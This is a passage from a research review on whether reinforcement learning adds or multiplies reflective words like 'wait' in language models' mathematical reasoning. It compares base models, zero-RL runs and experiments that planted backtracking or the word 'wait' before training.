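Other base models make the competence explanation unlikely. Kou and colleagues measured "wait" in many of them, and its frequency has little to do with how many problems they solve:

| Base model | Accuracy on MATH-500 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.2% to 67.0% | 0 |
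| Qwen3-14B | 66.5% to 79.2% | 0 to 0.03 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 4.1% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 1.96 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 51.2% | 4.94 |
| MiMo-7B | 65.8% | 4.95 |

The ranges come from evaluations under different set-ups. Qwen3-14B solves more problems than OLMo-3 but almost never writes "wait". The smallest Qwen3.5 model uses the word twice as often as the much more accurate 9-billion-parameter version, and the two sizes between them fall in order (1.31 at 2 billion parameters and 1.15 at 4 billion). The order stays the same when unfinished responses are left out, so text stuck in loops does not explain it.

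The high-rate models have reasoning data in common. Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B, which writes "wait" 4.18 times per 1,000 tokens, both had it in their pretraining mixtures. But "reasoning data" can mean many things. A collection of tidy worked solutions, for example, could teach a model a lot of mathematics without containing a single "wait". The Qwen3 base models hardly use the word, even though Alibaba's report on Qwen3 describes a pretraining stage with more reasoning and synthetic text. Kou and colleagues note that the report doesn't make clear whether the mixture included reasoning traces.

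Calling such a habit "pretrained" can be misleading, because reasoning traces come from reasoning models, many of which had gone through reinforcement learning. When OLMo-3 writes "wait" before its own reinforcement learning, it may be repeating a habit that reinforcement learning had strengthened in another model. Newer base models are therefore poor evidence about R1-Zero, whose base appeared before DeepSeek released R1's traces. The observation that DeepSeek-V3-Base could write "Wait, I'm overthinking" is better evidence about R1-Zero than any rate from OLMo-3 or MiMo.

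### Why Qwen2.5 seems both to reflect and not to

Liu and colleagues found Qwen2.5 to be the most reflective model family in their pilot study, while Kou and colleagues found no "wait" in 424,454 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B. These findings are compatible, mainly because Liu and colleagues deliberately did not count "wait". A model that writes "recheck" and "let's correct it" would count as reflective in their study but not in Kou and colleagues' study.

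Even with identical word lists, the studies could have given opposite impressions, because they used different units. Suppose that a model reflects in 0.6% of its responses, as Zhu and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and that every response has the same chance. The probability that at least one of eight responses to a question contains reflection is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.006)^8 \approx 4.7\%$$

That is about 24 of the 500 questions at a single temperature, and about 240 of the 40,000 responses overall, enough to show that reflection exists before reinforcement learning. But if all the responses average 500 tokens and each reflective one contains a single marker, the rate is only 0.012 markers per 1,000 tokens, and Kou and colleagues treat a marker as absent below 0.05.

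Temperature does not explain the gap. Liu and colleagues saw more reflection at higher temperatures, and Kou and colleagues sampled the base models at 1.0, the top of the range Liu and colleagues tested. The choice of template also seems to matter little for the Qwen2.5 family. Qwen2.5-32B solved between 10.8% and 50.4% of MATH-500 depending on the set-up, but it never or almost never wrote "wait" in any of them.

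For other models, the rate can depend heavily on the prompt. The OLMo-3 base model writes "wait" 4.62 times per 1,000 tokens on GSM8K, but only 0.03 times on science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, where the official prompt begins with five worked examples. The two tests also differ in subject, but Kou and colleagues connect the low rate with the prompt. A model that rarely writes a word under one prompt may therefore write it more often under another.

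These counts don't measure whether a model can correct an error. Shah and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models on planted errors, and the larger ones recovered more often, although Qwen2.5 models almost never write "wait". OLMo-2 also learned to recover from errors during its main pretraining stage, but its finished 7-billion-parameter base model still writes "wait" only about once in 6,000 tokens.

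A model may even be able to revise its reasoning after "wait" without being likely to write the word itself. Kou and colleagues inserted either "Wait," or the neutral "Next," after a correct step in reasoning by Qwen2.5-32B. As judged by a language model, the base model went back and revised the step 36 percentage points more often after "Wait,". They treat this result as exploratory, and the judge agreed only weakly with human annotators in a check on 40 continuations. A second, automatic measure based on changed values showed no difference between the two words, but it was even less reliable, with only 5 of 50 flagged cases confirmed. The size of the effect is unknown, though its direction fits the experiments with OLMo-2.

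DeepSeek-V3-Base probably belongs with these models. It could write "wait" and then make a second attempt, but DeepSeek describes the word as nearly absent early in R1-Zero's training, which suggests that the base model seldom did this. Reinforcement learning can amplify such a rare behaviour, but that doesn't explain why training would favour "wait" over "recheck", "however" or a silent correction.

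## Does reinforcement learning add the markers or multiply those already there?

Reinforcement learning rarely seems to add "wait" to a model's output if the base model doesn't already write it. Kou and colleagues looked for the word in 18 models trained from such bases, and it stayed almost absent in 17. When the base does write "wait", reinforcement learning often makes the word more frequent, but this depends on the details of the training. Of two recipes applied to the same base, only one multiplied the word.

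### Eighteen runs from bases without "wait"

The 18 zero-RL runs start from nine base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Other groups had released 14 of the trained models, and Kou and colleagues trained the remaining four. The runs use GRPO, Dr. GRPO (a variant that drops the division by response length) or PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate how well a response is going. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. In 17 of the runs, the final model wrote "wait" less than once per 20,000 tokens.

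Kou and colleagues decided what would count as a counterexample before they tested the released models. The base model must write "wait" fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens, and the final model must write it at least 0.05 times per 1,000. The 95% interval for the final model's rate must also lie entirely above the interval for the base model's, so that a few chance occurrences don't count as a new behavior.

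They added a second rule when the first non-Qwen models scored far below their published accuracy. Under this rule, a released run counted only if it reached at least half its published MATH-500 score and fewer than 20% of its responses hit the length limit. The rule hardly affected the result, since 22 of 23 runs support the claim without it, although adding an exclusion rule midway can bias a study. Raising the threshold to 0.1 leaves the same single exception, and lowering it to 0.02 adds one more.

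Some of the gain in accuracy comes from learning the expected answer format. Because Qwen2.5-32B's starting score depends heavily on the prompt, Open-Reasoner-Zero's run from this base model gained 81 points and SimpleRL-Zoo's only 33. Even the smaller gain is large, but neither run introduced the word "wait".

These bases can learn to write "wait". DeepSeek fine-tuned the same Qwen2.5-32B on R1's reasoning traces, and the resulting model writes "wait" 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens. Of 14 models that developers made by fine-tuning bases without the word on reasoning traces, 13 write it.

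The word's absence from Kou and colleagues' sample of Qwen2.5-32B output doesn't mean that reinforcement learning had no instances of it to reinforce. The sample can't rule out a rate of one in 115,000 tokens, so the word may well have appeared during training without gaining a lasting advantage.

The result is much stronger for some models than for others. Of the 18 runs, 14 start from Qwen2.5 models, three from Qwen3 models and one from another company's model, Mistral-Small-24B. After training, the Mistral model's output contained 7 matches for "wait" in 1.5 million tokens. The few genuine uses were all "But wait!" after the final answer, and the other matches came from garbled text.

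### The exception

The one counterexample is General-Reasoner, a released zero-RL recipe, applied to Qwen3-4B. Kou and colleagues found a single "wait" in 434,190 tokens from the base model, and 0.29 per 1,000 tokens from the trained model. Most uses open a sentence that corrects something, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." The word appeared without an unusually large gain in accuracy, which rose by 7.8 points, one of the smallest increases among the 18 runs.

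The rate is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 0.34, but three more sampling seeds gave 0.18, 0.15 and 0.14. The interval assumes each use is independent, but a model that has written "wait" once in a response is probably more likely to write it again. All the estimates are still well above the threshold.

Kou and colleagues suggest that the word was latent in this base, meaning pretraining had taught it without making the model likely to write it. They point to the extra reasoning data in Qwen3's pretraining, whose exact contents are unclear. The three Qwen3 runs look different from the rest. General-Reasoner's run from Qwen3-14B rose from 0 to 0.04, just under the threshold. Kou and colleagues' own run from Qwen3-4B started at 0.02, reached 0.08 at steps 100 and 200, and fell back to 0.03 by step 400. None of the 15 runs from Qwen2.5 and Mistral ended above 0.01.

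But latent reflection in the base model cannot be the whole explanation, because two runs from the same 4-billion-parameter base ended at 0.29 and 0.03. Zhu and colleagues used borrowed reasoning to show that Qwen2.5 also has latent reflection in a similar sense, yet zero-RL on Qwen2.5 models doesn't bring out "wait". Without a way to measure what is latent before training, one could use this explanation for any word that appears later.

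Another experiment on the same base model also supports the idea. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. The trained model wrote "wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base. Responses also doubled in length, from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens. The rate of "wait" per 1,000 tokens rose from about 0.09 to 0.88, a bit less than tenfold.

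Under these conditions the base is already above 0.05, so it would not count as a base without the word under Kou and colleagues' rule. It seems to write "wait" rarely rather than never, and this training multiplied its use. The choice of training recipe also looks important. Zhang and colleagues' model solves 84.4% of MATH-500, and Kou and colleagues' model from the same base solves 84.1%, but only the first uses "wait" regularly. Part of the difference in "wait" use may come from how they counted the word, since Zhang and colleagues used harder problems and a lower temperature.

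Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest how training could bring out a word already latent in the base model. Their trained model nearly always begins "Alright, I have this problem...", while the base model opens in many different ways. They cite earlier work that treats "Alright" as a cue from Qwen3's training data. To test how much the trained model had to contribute, they generated responses with the base model, substituting the trained model's token only at the 4% or so of positions where the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. These responses averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly as long as the trained model's.

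Changing a few words can thus redirect the rest of a response. If "wait" belongs to the same conversational style as "Alright", reinforcement learning might make it more frequent largely by changing how responses begin. One could test this by forcing the untrained base to start with "Alright" and counting "wait" in what follows. When Zhang and colleagues forced that opening, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, an increase about a third as large as the gain from training.

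### Bases that already write the word

Kou and colleagues tracked the word "wait" during RL-Zero, the Allen Institute's zero-RL run on mathematics from the OLMo-3 base. Its rate climbed from 4.9 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17.0 at step 1,900 and was 12.4 in the released final model. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 52% to 85%. Sampling variation does not explain the increase in "wait", since across six sampling seeds the rate averaged 12.7 in the final model, with a standard deviation of 1.6, and 5.1 in the base, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

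The model mostly used the markers in the same way as before, but more often. About 89% of the uses still opened a sentence. Repeats in chains such as "Wait, wait" account for only a small part of the growth. They rose from 12% to 21% of all uses, but without them the rate still rose about 2.2-fold, compared with 2.5-fold overall.

The growth was greatest on easy problems. The rate rose from 4.6 to 17.1 per 1,000 tokens on GSM8K's grade-school questions, but only from 5.0 to 7.4 on AIME 2024. These figures exclude unfinished responses, so the AIME figure may leave out some of the longest attempts. Still, if "wait" had spread mainly where a solution needed checking, the rise should have been larger on the harder contest problems.

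On MMLU-Pro, OLMo-3's base model hardly writes "wait", and the rate rose from 0.03 to 0.22 after reinforcement learning. Anyone who tested OLMo-3 only on these questions would wrongly conclude that reinforcement learning had added the word, which the base model already uses freely with some other prompts. A similar mistake is possible with Qwen3-4B, although nobody has identified a prompt that makes its base model use "wait" as freely.

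MiMo-7B also started with the word and used it more after zero-RL. Developers have applied reinforcement learning to several fine-tuned models too, with mixed results:

| Model | Starting point | "Wait" before | "Wait" after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 RL-Zero | base model | 4.94 | 12.4 | 2.5 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | base model | 4.95 | 6.62 | 1.3 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | fine-tuned model | 3.77 | 6.65 | 1.8 |
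| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | fine-tuned model | 1.56 | 2.58 | 1.7 |
| Light-R1-14B (finished responses) | fine-tuned model | 2.79 | 3.21 | 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR (finished responses) | fine-tuned model | 3.65 | 4.07 | 1.1 |
| OLMo-3 Think 7B | fine-tuned model | 3.86 | 4.52 | 1.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 Think 32B | fine-tuned model | 4.52 | 4.23 | 0.9 |

The rates are per 1,000 tokens on MATH-500. Kou and colleagues used different sampling settings for different models, so the ratios are only a rough guide to which recipe had the larger effect.

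Reinforcement learning can still raise the marker rate after fine-tuning on reasoning traces. Fine-tuning lowered MiMo's rate from 4.95 to 3.77, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 6.65, almost exactly where the zero-RL run ended. The two OLMo-3 Think models changed little, possibly because fine-tuning had left little room for further growth.

OLMo-3 Think differs from RL-Zero in more than its starting point. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on the models, the developers first fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on about 2.3 million examples, including reasoning traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then trained it to prefer a strong model's responses over a weak model's. The reinforcement learning that followed covered coding, instruction following and general chat as well as mathematics, and a language model graded some of the responses. The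 rate might have stayed flat because of the earlier fine-tuning, the broader tasks or the different rewards.

### Two recipes from one base

Released models usually differ in both base and recipe, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects. Kou and colleagues therefore applied their own GRPO recipe to the OLMo-3 base for 400 steps and tested the resulting models the same way as the released RL-Zero run. They trained once with a small KL penalty (weight 0.001) and once with none.

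They fixed the criteria before making the comparison. The recipe would count as multiplying "wait" if the 95% interval for the rate, relative to the base, lay entirely above 1.2. It would count as not multiplying the word if the interval included 1 or lay entirely below 1.2. They applied the test both to all responses and to finished ones, and if the two disagreed, the outcome was undetermined. After 400 steps, the rates relative to the base were:

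| Training run | All responses | Finished responses |
|---|---|---|
| Released OLMo-3 RL-Zero | 1.58 | 1.70 |
| Kou and colleagues, small KL penalty | 0.97 (0.91 to 1.04) | 1.13 (1.05 to 1.22) |
| Kou and colleagues, no KL penalty | 0.81 (0.76 to 0.87) | 0.93 (0.85 to 1.01) |

Without the penalty, the recipe did not multiply the word on either measure. The interval for finished responses includes 1, so it is safer to say that the rate didn't rise than that it fell. With the penalty, the outcome was undetermined, because the interval for finished responses meets neither criterion.

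This is the best evidence that a base model's existing use of "wait" is not enough to make the word multiply. Both recipes started from the same model, but only the released one increased its use of "wait". The same GRPO recipe also removed "wait" from another model after fine-tuning had introduced it.

The cause of the difference is still unknown. The *Olmo 3* report lists several changes to standard GRPO. The developers discard groups in which every response earned the same reward, and replace them to keep the batch the same size. They also use a token-level loss, which divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch and so gives longer responses more weight. Any of these changes could affect how often the model writes "wait", as could the choice of problems, the length limit or the learning rate.

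The KL penalty is an unlikely explanation on its own. In Kou and colleagues' recipe, the version with the penalty stayed closer to the base model's rate, as one would expect. The penalty could preserve an existing rate, but it has no obvious way to multiply that rate by 1.58.

The released run may also have trained the model more in 400 steps, because a step can involve more responses or a larger update in one recipe than in another. Slower training would explain why Kou and colleagues' version with the penalty stayed near 1, but it is a weaker explanation for the version without the penalty, where the rate in all responses dropped by about a fifth.

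Finding the cause would require starting from OLMo-3 and changing one part of the recipe at a time. Kou and colleagues planned to test the KL penalty and length pressure this way, using a base model that already writes the word, but they did not run the test. They also trained each version only once, so part of the difference could be chance.

### Reports that reflection emerges during training

Several groups report that reflection emerged during their training runs. The strongest evidence comes from SimpleRL-Zoo, in which Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to label behaviours in each model's answers to OlympiadBench problems. They did this from the start of training, so their results show how common these behaviours were initially as well as how much they increased.

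The trend depended on the model family. In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning behaviours were common from the start and hardly changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small-24B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, verification and working through cases were uncommon at first and became three to four times as common. Mistral-Small-24B changed most sharply, with verification and backtracking rising from nearly 0% of responses to about 50%. Zeng and colleagues describe this as reflection emerging "from scratch".

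Longer responses can't account for a change that large. If 1% of responses contained a check and every response became four times as long, the share would rise only to about 4%, assuming checks were placed at random. The judge may have made mistakes, but it would have had to wrongly find checks in a great many responses to produce the result. In one example that is easy to recognise as real checking, the trained model substitutes its first solution back into the original expression, finds that it fails, and writes "let's try another possibility".

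Kou and colleagues found almost no "wait" in the same trained Mistral model, so the checking apparently spread there without the famous word.

Even here, "from scratch" may overstate what reinforcement learning did, because a behaviour in nearly 0% of responses can still occur often enough in training for GRPO to reinforce it. But Zeng and colleagues' result is a serious objection to the view that reinforcement learning merely repeats what the base model already does, because the behaviour rose from nearly 0% to half of responses.

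The 18-run comparison also largely omits the models in which Zeng and colleagues saw the most growth. It includes no run from Llama. Kou and colleagues tested the trained DeepSeek-Math-7B, but it solved only 19.2% of MATH-500 in their evaluation, compared with a published 39.6%, so they excluded it under their second rule. They also found no "wait" in its output, but this is weak evidence because the model performed so far below its reported level.

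*SRPO* (2025), a report from the Kwaipilot team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, offers a weaker case for emergence. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics and then on a mixture that included code. The share of responses with reflective expressions gradually rose during training, which the team takes as a sign that the model developed "self-verification". The prompt contained no hint to reflect, and the team removed the KL penalty to let the model move further from its base.

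The report describes "little evidence" of checking early in training, but gives no separate rate for the base model. The team measured the share of responses containing at least one expression from a list that includes "but" and "maybe", so longer responses alone would raise it. Kou and colleagues found "wait" at most once per 100,000 tokens in each of three other zero-RL models trained from Qwen2.5-32B. The rise that Kuaishou reports may therefore come mainly from other words on the list.

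*SRPO* also compares training the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on mathematics alone and on code alone. The model trained on mathematics began to write longer responses and re-examine its steps, while the one trained on code kept its responses short and often gave the solution directly. The problems used in reinforcement learning therefore influenced which of the base model's inherited habits grew.

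*Ring-Zero* reports that a trillion-parameter model learned to verify its own work without being rewarded for it. The paper's 104-billion-parameter model needed a hand-designed reward to encourage verification and a structured format. If that difference is due to size, experiments on smaller models could miss reflection that emerges only in very large ones.

The evidence for self-verification is one response about the volume of liquid in a cylindrical tank. The model compares its result with a known formula, writes "Wait, in the integration approach", and then confirms the calculation. The developers say that the base model rarely writes step-by-step derivations, but they don't report how often it checked its work or wrote "wait". The response therefore shows that the trained model can check its work, but it can't show whether training made this more common.

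The paper introducing DAPO, a variant of GRPO, gave a similar example of emerging reflection from another run, a response that contained "wait a moment". The example turned out to be unrepresentative, as Kou and colleagues later found that the released model writes "wait" less than once in 100,000 tokens.

The trillion-parameter base may also have learned some of its reflection before zero-RL. It belongs to the Ling 2.5 series. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that the developers of the previous series, Ling 2.0, added written-out reasoning during a 600-billion-token part of mid-training to "pre-activate" the models' reasoning. If they did something similar for Ling 2.5, its base was trained on step-by-step reasoning before zero-RL began. That text might still not have included "wait", because it could have consisted of tidy solutions with no changes of approach.

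The developers suggest that the model inherited phrases such as "brain fart" from internet forums in its pretraining data. They also describe early reinforcement learning as unlocking dormant abilities, and say that it can build only on knowledge the model already has. In their account, what is new is how the model combines and uses that knowledge.

### Larger models and longer runs

The 18-run comparison covers models of up to 32 billion parameters, trained with outcome rewards on mathematics in English. Larger models, other languages or rewards for individual steps might give different results. Kou and colleagues repeated the training with a second random seed only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so their intervals mostly reflect variation in a finished model's output rather than variation between training runs.

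Their main measurement also concerns one word, so it misses any checking that a model does without writing it.

R1-Zero is far larger than any of these models, and its use of "wait" spiked only after step 8,000, whereas Kou and colleagues' runs lasted 400 steps. The amount of training per step differs between recipes, but if DeepSeek had stopped R1-Zero at step 400, it would probably have looked like one of the 17 runs in which the word never became common. Some of those runs might also have shown a late rise if they had continued.

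## What happens when reflection is planted in a model before reinforcement learning?

Several groups have made different versions of a starting model and applied the same reinforcement learning to each, which can show cause more directly than comparing released models. Their results seem to conflict. One group planted checking and backtracking in a model, trained it on a number puzzle, and found that both behaviors increased, but another planted the word "wait", trained the model on mathematics, and found that the word disappeared.

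### Priming a model to backtrack

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) compared two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. From 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, the player can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models scored poorly at first, and both trained for 250 steps of PPO with the same settings. Qwen's responses became much longer around step 30, and its accuracy climbed to about 60%, while Llama finished at about 30%.

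To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviours in the responses: verification, backtracking (dropping an approach that fails), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. The Qwen base model showed all four more often than the Llama base model. Qwen's verification and backtracking increased as its accuracy rose, while Llama showed little of either throughout.

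This was only a correlation, so Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama the missing behaviours. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote Countdown solutions under instructions to use only certain behaviours. The team then fine-tuned the base models on 1,000 of these solutions, a step they call priming. They made five sets of examples, all with backtracking. One set had backtracking alone, three each added one other behaviour, and one had all four. Llama primed this way could match or exceed Qwen after the same reinforcement learning.

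In the Llama model primed with all four planted behaviours, backtracking and verification became more common during reinforcement learning, while setting subgoals and working backwards became rarer. Longer responses cannot explain this, because they would have raised all four counts. A reflection bonus cannot explain it either, because the reward was 1 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the right format. But each of the two declining behaviours persisted through training when the examples paired it with backtracking alone, so whether it lasted seems to have depended on which other behaviours the model had.

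One control set left the reasoning empty, and another replaced it with placeholder text as long as the real examples. Llama stayed at about 30% to 35% with either set, so extra length alone did not help. Priming with empty reasoning also made Qwen stop exploring the behaviours it had shown naturally, so a small amount of fine-tuning can remove reflection as well as add it.

In another set, every solution showed the four behaviours but reached a wrong answer. Llama did just as well after priming on this set as after priming on correct solutions. That makes sense if priming only supplies a way of working, because the model can then learn from the reward during reinforcement learning which answers are right.

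Priming on Countdown solutions might only help with Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried changing the pretraining data. Backtracking and verification were infrequent in the 200,000 documents they sampled from two collections of mathematical web text. They used one of these collections, OpenWebMath, to build two sets of 8.3 million tokens, one rich in the four behaviours and one with very little of them. After further training on the rich set, Llama matched Qwen on Countdown and kept showing the behaviours throughout reinforcement learning. Llama trained on the other set improved little.

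A Qwen model rewrote all the web documents as questions, thoughts and answers, and for the rich set it was instructed to include the behaviours. The experiment therefore shows that adding written-out checking to the training text can work, but not that ordinary web text contains enough of it.

### Backtracking or just practice?

The primed models might have improved because their training on 1,000 worked Countdown solutions taught them Countdown arithmetic. The controls with empty reasoning don't rule this out, because they were trained without any worked solutions.

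In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared models fine-tuned on Countdown solutions that went straight to the answer with models fine-tuned on solutions that contained a set number of backtracks. To create the backtracks, a program searched through the possible steps and inserted wrong branches. In one example, the text reaches a wrong total, continues, "Wait, this doesn't lead to the correct solution", and returns to an earlier step, so fine-tuning teaches the model the word "wait" along with backtracking.

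The team did the same for two other puzzles: Sudoku and Arc-1D, in which the player infers the rule that transforms a row of coloured cells. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had these accuracies:

| Puzzle | No backtracks | 1 backtrack | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D | 90.1% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Countdown | 38.9% | 69.7% | 60.8% | 32.4% |
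| Sudoku | 14.4% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 0.0% |

"Medium" and "high" mean two and three backtracks for Arc-1D and Countdown, and five and ten for Sudoku.

Practice in arithmetic is unlikely to explain the gains from priming. Flawless solutions offer the same practice, but the Countdown row shows that the Qwen model did far better with one backtrack. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct showed a similar gap, scoring 37.6% after flawless solutions and 63.0% after one backtrack. The Qwen model scored higher on Countdown with no such fine-tuning (47.9%) than after flawless solutions. The flawless solutions may therefore have done harm by teaching it to commit to its first attempt.

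Cai and colleagues conclude that harder puzzles need more backtracking, but the evidence is uneven. On Sudoku, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 28.9% with five backtracks but zero with one or ten, which looks more like unstable training than a smooth optimum. The 7-billion-parameter version's scores followed a more regular pattern (11.8%, 20.8%, 32.1% and 28.0%). Difficulty also doesn't distinguish the other two puzzles, Arc-1D and Countdown, since the smaller model solved only 1.8% and 0.4% of them, respectively, before any training.

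The study reports no counts of backtracks in the trained models' output, but average response lengths suggest how common they were. On Countdown, responses averaged 109 tokens when the examples were flawless and 796 when each example contained one backtrack. A short detour like the one quoted above adds only about 50 tokens, so the model was probably backtracking far more often than its examples did, unless many responses ran long for some other reason. On Arc-1D, each additional planted backtrack added about 200 tokens (270, 474, 665 and 889), as expected if the model roughly kept the planted number.

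The team also shuffled the examples, so that each question came with a well-formed solution to a different question, backtracking included. Reinforcement learning then barely improved the model. In one Countdown response, the model wrote "Wait", returned to an earlier step and said that 933 matched the problem, then submitted an expression that equals −1,377.

Here the model kept using the reflection word even though it did no real checking. Reinforcement learning could do little to change this, because the model almost never earned the reward for a correct answer. A reflection word can therefore persist through training without helping the model.

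Training on examples with backtracking also gave better results in a preliminary test on the MATH competition problems. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 25.7% after training on examples with one backtrack and 20.8% after training on flawless ones. But the flawless examples were the solutions supplied with the problems, while the backtracking examples had been rewritten by a much stronger model to add an error and a recovery, so some of the gain could come from that model's writing.

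### Planting the word "wait"

Kou and colleagues planted the word "wait" in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model that almost never wrote it, by fine-tuning the model on 512 short, correct reasoning traces. The word appeared in these traces only as a sentence opener, "Wait,". The researchers then trained the model for 400 steps with the same GRPO recipe as in their zero-RL runs. Before the experiment, they predicted that reinforcement learning would make the word more frequent.

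Reinforcement learning erased the planted reflection. The model wrote "wait" 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens after fine-tuning, but not once in about 3.1 million tokens after 400 steps of reinforcement learning. Over those steps, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the average response shrank from 2,466 tokens to 767.

The shorter responses suggest that the token limit is a confound. After fine-tuning, 48.4% of responses hit the limit of 3,072 tokens and so earned no reward. The reported rates imply that these unfinished responses contained about 24 uses of "wait" each, compared with about 13 in finished ones. GRPO would then make the word less likely even if it did no harm to the reasoning, because it was more common in responses that hit the limit.

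"Wait," vanished just as completely in a version with fewer unfinished responses. The team planted the word with only 64 traces, and 18.5% of responses hit the length limit. Its use fell from 1.60 times per 1,000 tokens to twice in about 2.5 million tokens.

Kou and colleagues then repeated the 512-trace experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens. They set the criteria before training. If finished responses kept at least half their original rate of "wait", the earlier loss would count as an effect of the length limit. If they kept less than a fifth, training was penalising the word itself. They also ran a matching version in which the traces opened sentences with the neutral "Next," instead:

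| Planted opener | Length limit | "Wait" before RL | "Wait" after RL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait," | 3,072 | 7.52 | 0 | 41.0% to 77.6% |
| "Wait," | 8,192 | 7.45 | below 0.01 | 43.9% to 68.2% |
| "Next," | 8,192 | 0.02 | 0 | 40.2% to 66.6% |

The rates are per 1,000 tokens, and those in the second row cover only finished responses. In these responses, the rate fell to about 0.03% of its original value, far below the one-fifth threshold. Accuracy gains were similar with "Wait," and "Next," so the model did not need the planted word to improve.

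Kou and colleagues conclude that the control rules out length as the cause. This goes slightly too far, because 23.3% of responses still hit the higher limit before reinforcement learning. These unfinished responses were left out of the measurement but not the training, where they could still push "wait" down. But the share cut off fell only to 18.6% while "wait" disappeared almost entirely, so the word can't have been the main reason that responses reached the limit. The limit may have contributed to the loss of "wait", but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

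Planted openers can also fade when they have nothing to do with reflection. In the runs that planted "Next,", the model kept only 12% of its uses under the original limit. The model kept less of "wait", but "Next," is also an ordinary way to begin a step in a solution, and its use grew 4.83-fold in the runs where the traces had planted "Wait,". The remaining uses of "Next," may therefore reflect the model's usual style, which did not include "wait".

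### Competition between inherited styles

A model that has learned several ways to write a solution may settle on one of them during reinforcement learning and drop the rest, along with their vocabulary. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echo Chamber* with small models they pretrained from scratch, so they knew exactly which styles the models had seen. The pretraining data mixed mathematical documents with collections of worked solutions, some in code and others in ordinary language, and each collection had a recognisable format. The team then trained the models with PPO on grade-school problems, rewarding only correct answers.

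The models quickly converged on the format of a single collection, in one case within the first pass through the problems. That format was not always the most common one at the start. One model with 150 million parameters began with 62% of its solutions in the format of a collection called OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% in that of another, TinyGSM, but ended up writing almost entirely in the TinyGSM format.

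A simple calculation shows how a minority style can win. Suppose that a model uses style A in a share $x$ of its responses and style B in the rest, and that the two styles give correct answers with probabilities $a$ and $b$. The expected reward is $xa + (1-x)b$. If a single adjustable score $\theta$ sets the share through the usual logistic function, the reward changes with that score at the rate

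$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = x(1-x)(a-b)$$

where $J$ is the expected reward. Style A grows whenever it is more accurate, however rare it is, but it grows slowly at first if it is very rare. The factor $x(1-x)$ is about 0.20 when $x$ is 28% and about 0.01 when $x$ is 1%. An inherited habit could therefore stay nearly invisible for a long time and then spread quickly.

Real training was less predictable than the calculation. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model began with a similar mix of formats but converged on OpenMathInstruct1, although its TinyGSM-style answers had been more accurate at the start. Its final accuracy was also lower. A one-billion-parameter model converged on ordinary language, which had been its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM. The researchers suggest that the larger model had more capacity to answer correctly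 in words. The calculation treats $a$ and $b$ as fixed, but a style's accuracy can change during training.

A stronger KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.001, preserved some of the ordinary-language solutions. GRPO produced the same convergence as PPO but was less stable.

These experiments tracked formats rather than reflection, so they can only suggest what happened to the planted "wait". Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B already had a style of solving problems without the word, and fine-tuning on 512 traces added a second style that used it. If reinforcement learning favoured the older style, "wait" would have disappeared along with the newer one. The shorter responses and the growing use of "Next," fit this account. One could test it by checking whether other features of the planted traces vanished at the same time.

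### Why planted reflection grows or disappears

The simplest reason for the opposite results is that checking pays unusually well in Countdown. The player knows the target, so comparing it with the latest result shows whether an attempt has failed. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the model recognises every failure, its chance of success within $k$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

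If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 65%. Responses in which the model detects a failure and tries again will then earn more rewards than responses that stop after one attempt, so reinforcement learning will favour them.

A competition problem rarely comes with a target that the model can compare its answer to. Rechecking may find an error, but it may also replace a right answer with a wrong one, as Liu and colleagues saw in a larger Qwen2.5-Math base model. Reflection on these problems therefore has to be fairly accurate to be worth its length. The task matters even among puzzles. Cai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning without any fine-tuning on backtracking usually produced responses that went straight to an answer, except on Countdown.

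The experiments also differed in what they planted. The Countdown examples demonstrated abandoning a failed attempt and trying another, a behaviour that could itself earn rewards. In the mathematics experiment, sentences in the same traces could open with either "Wait" or "Next", which suggests that few of the sentences after "Wait" revised anything. Such an opener adds tokens without improving the answer, so reinforcement learning would not favour keeping it.

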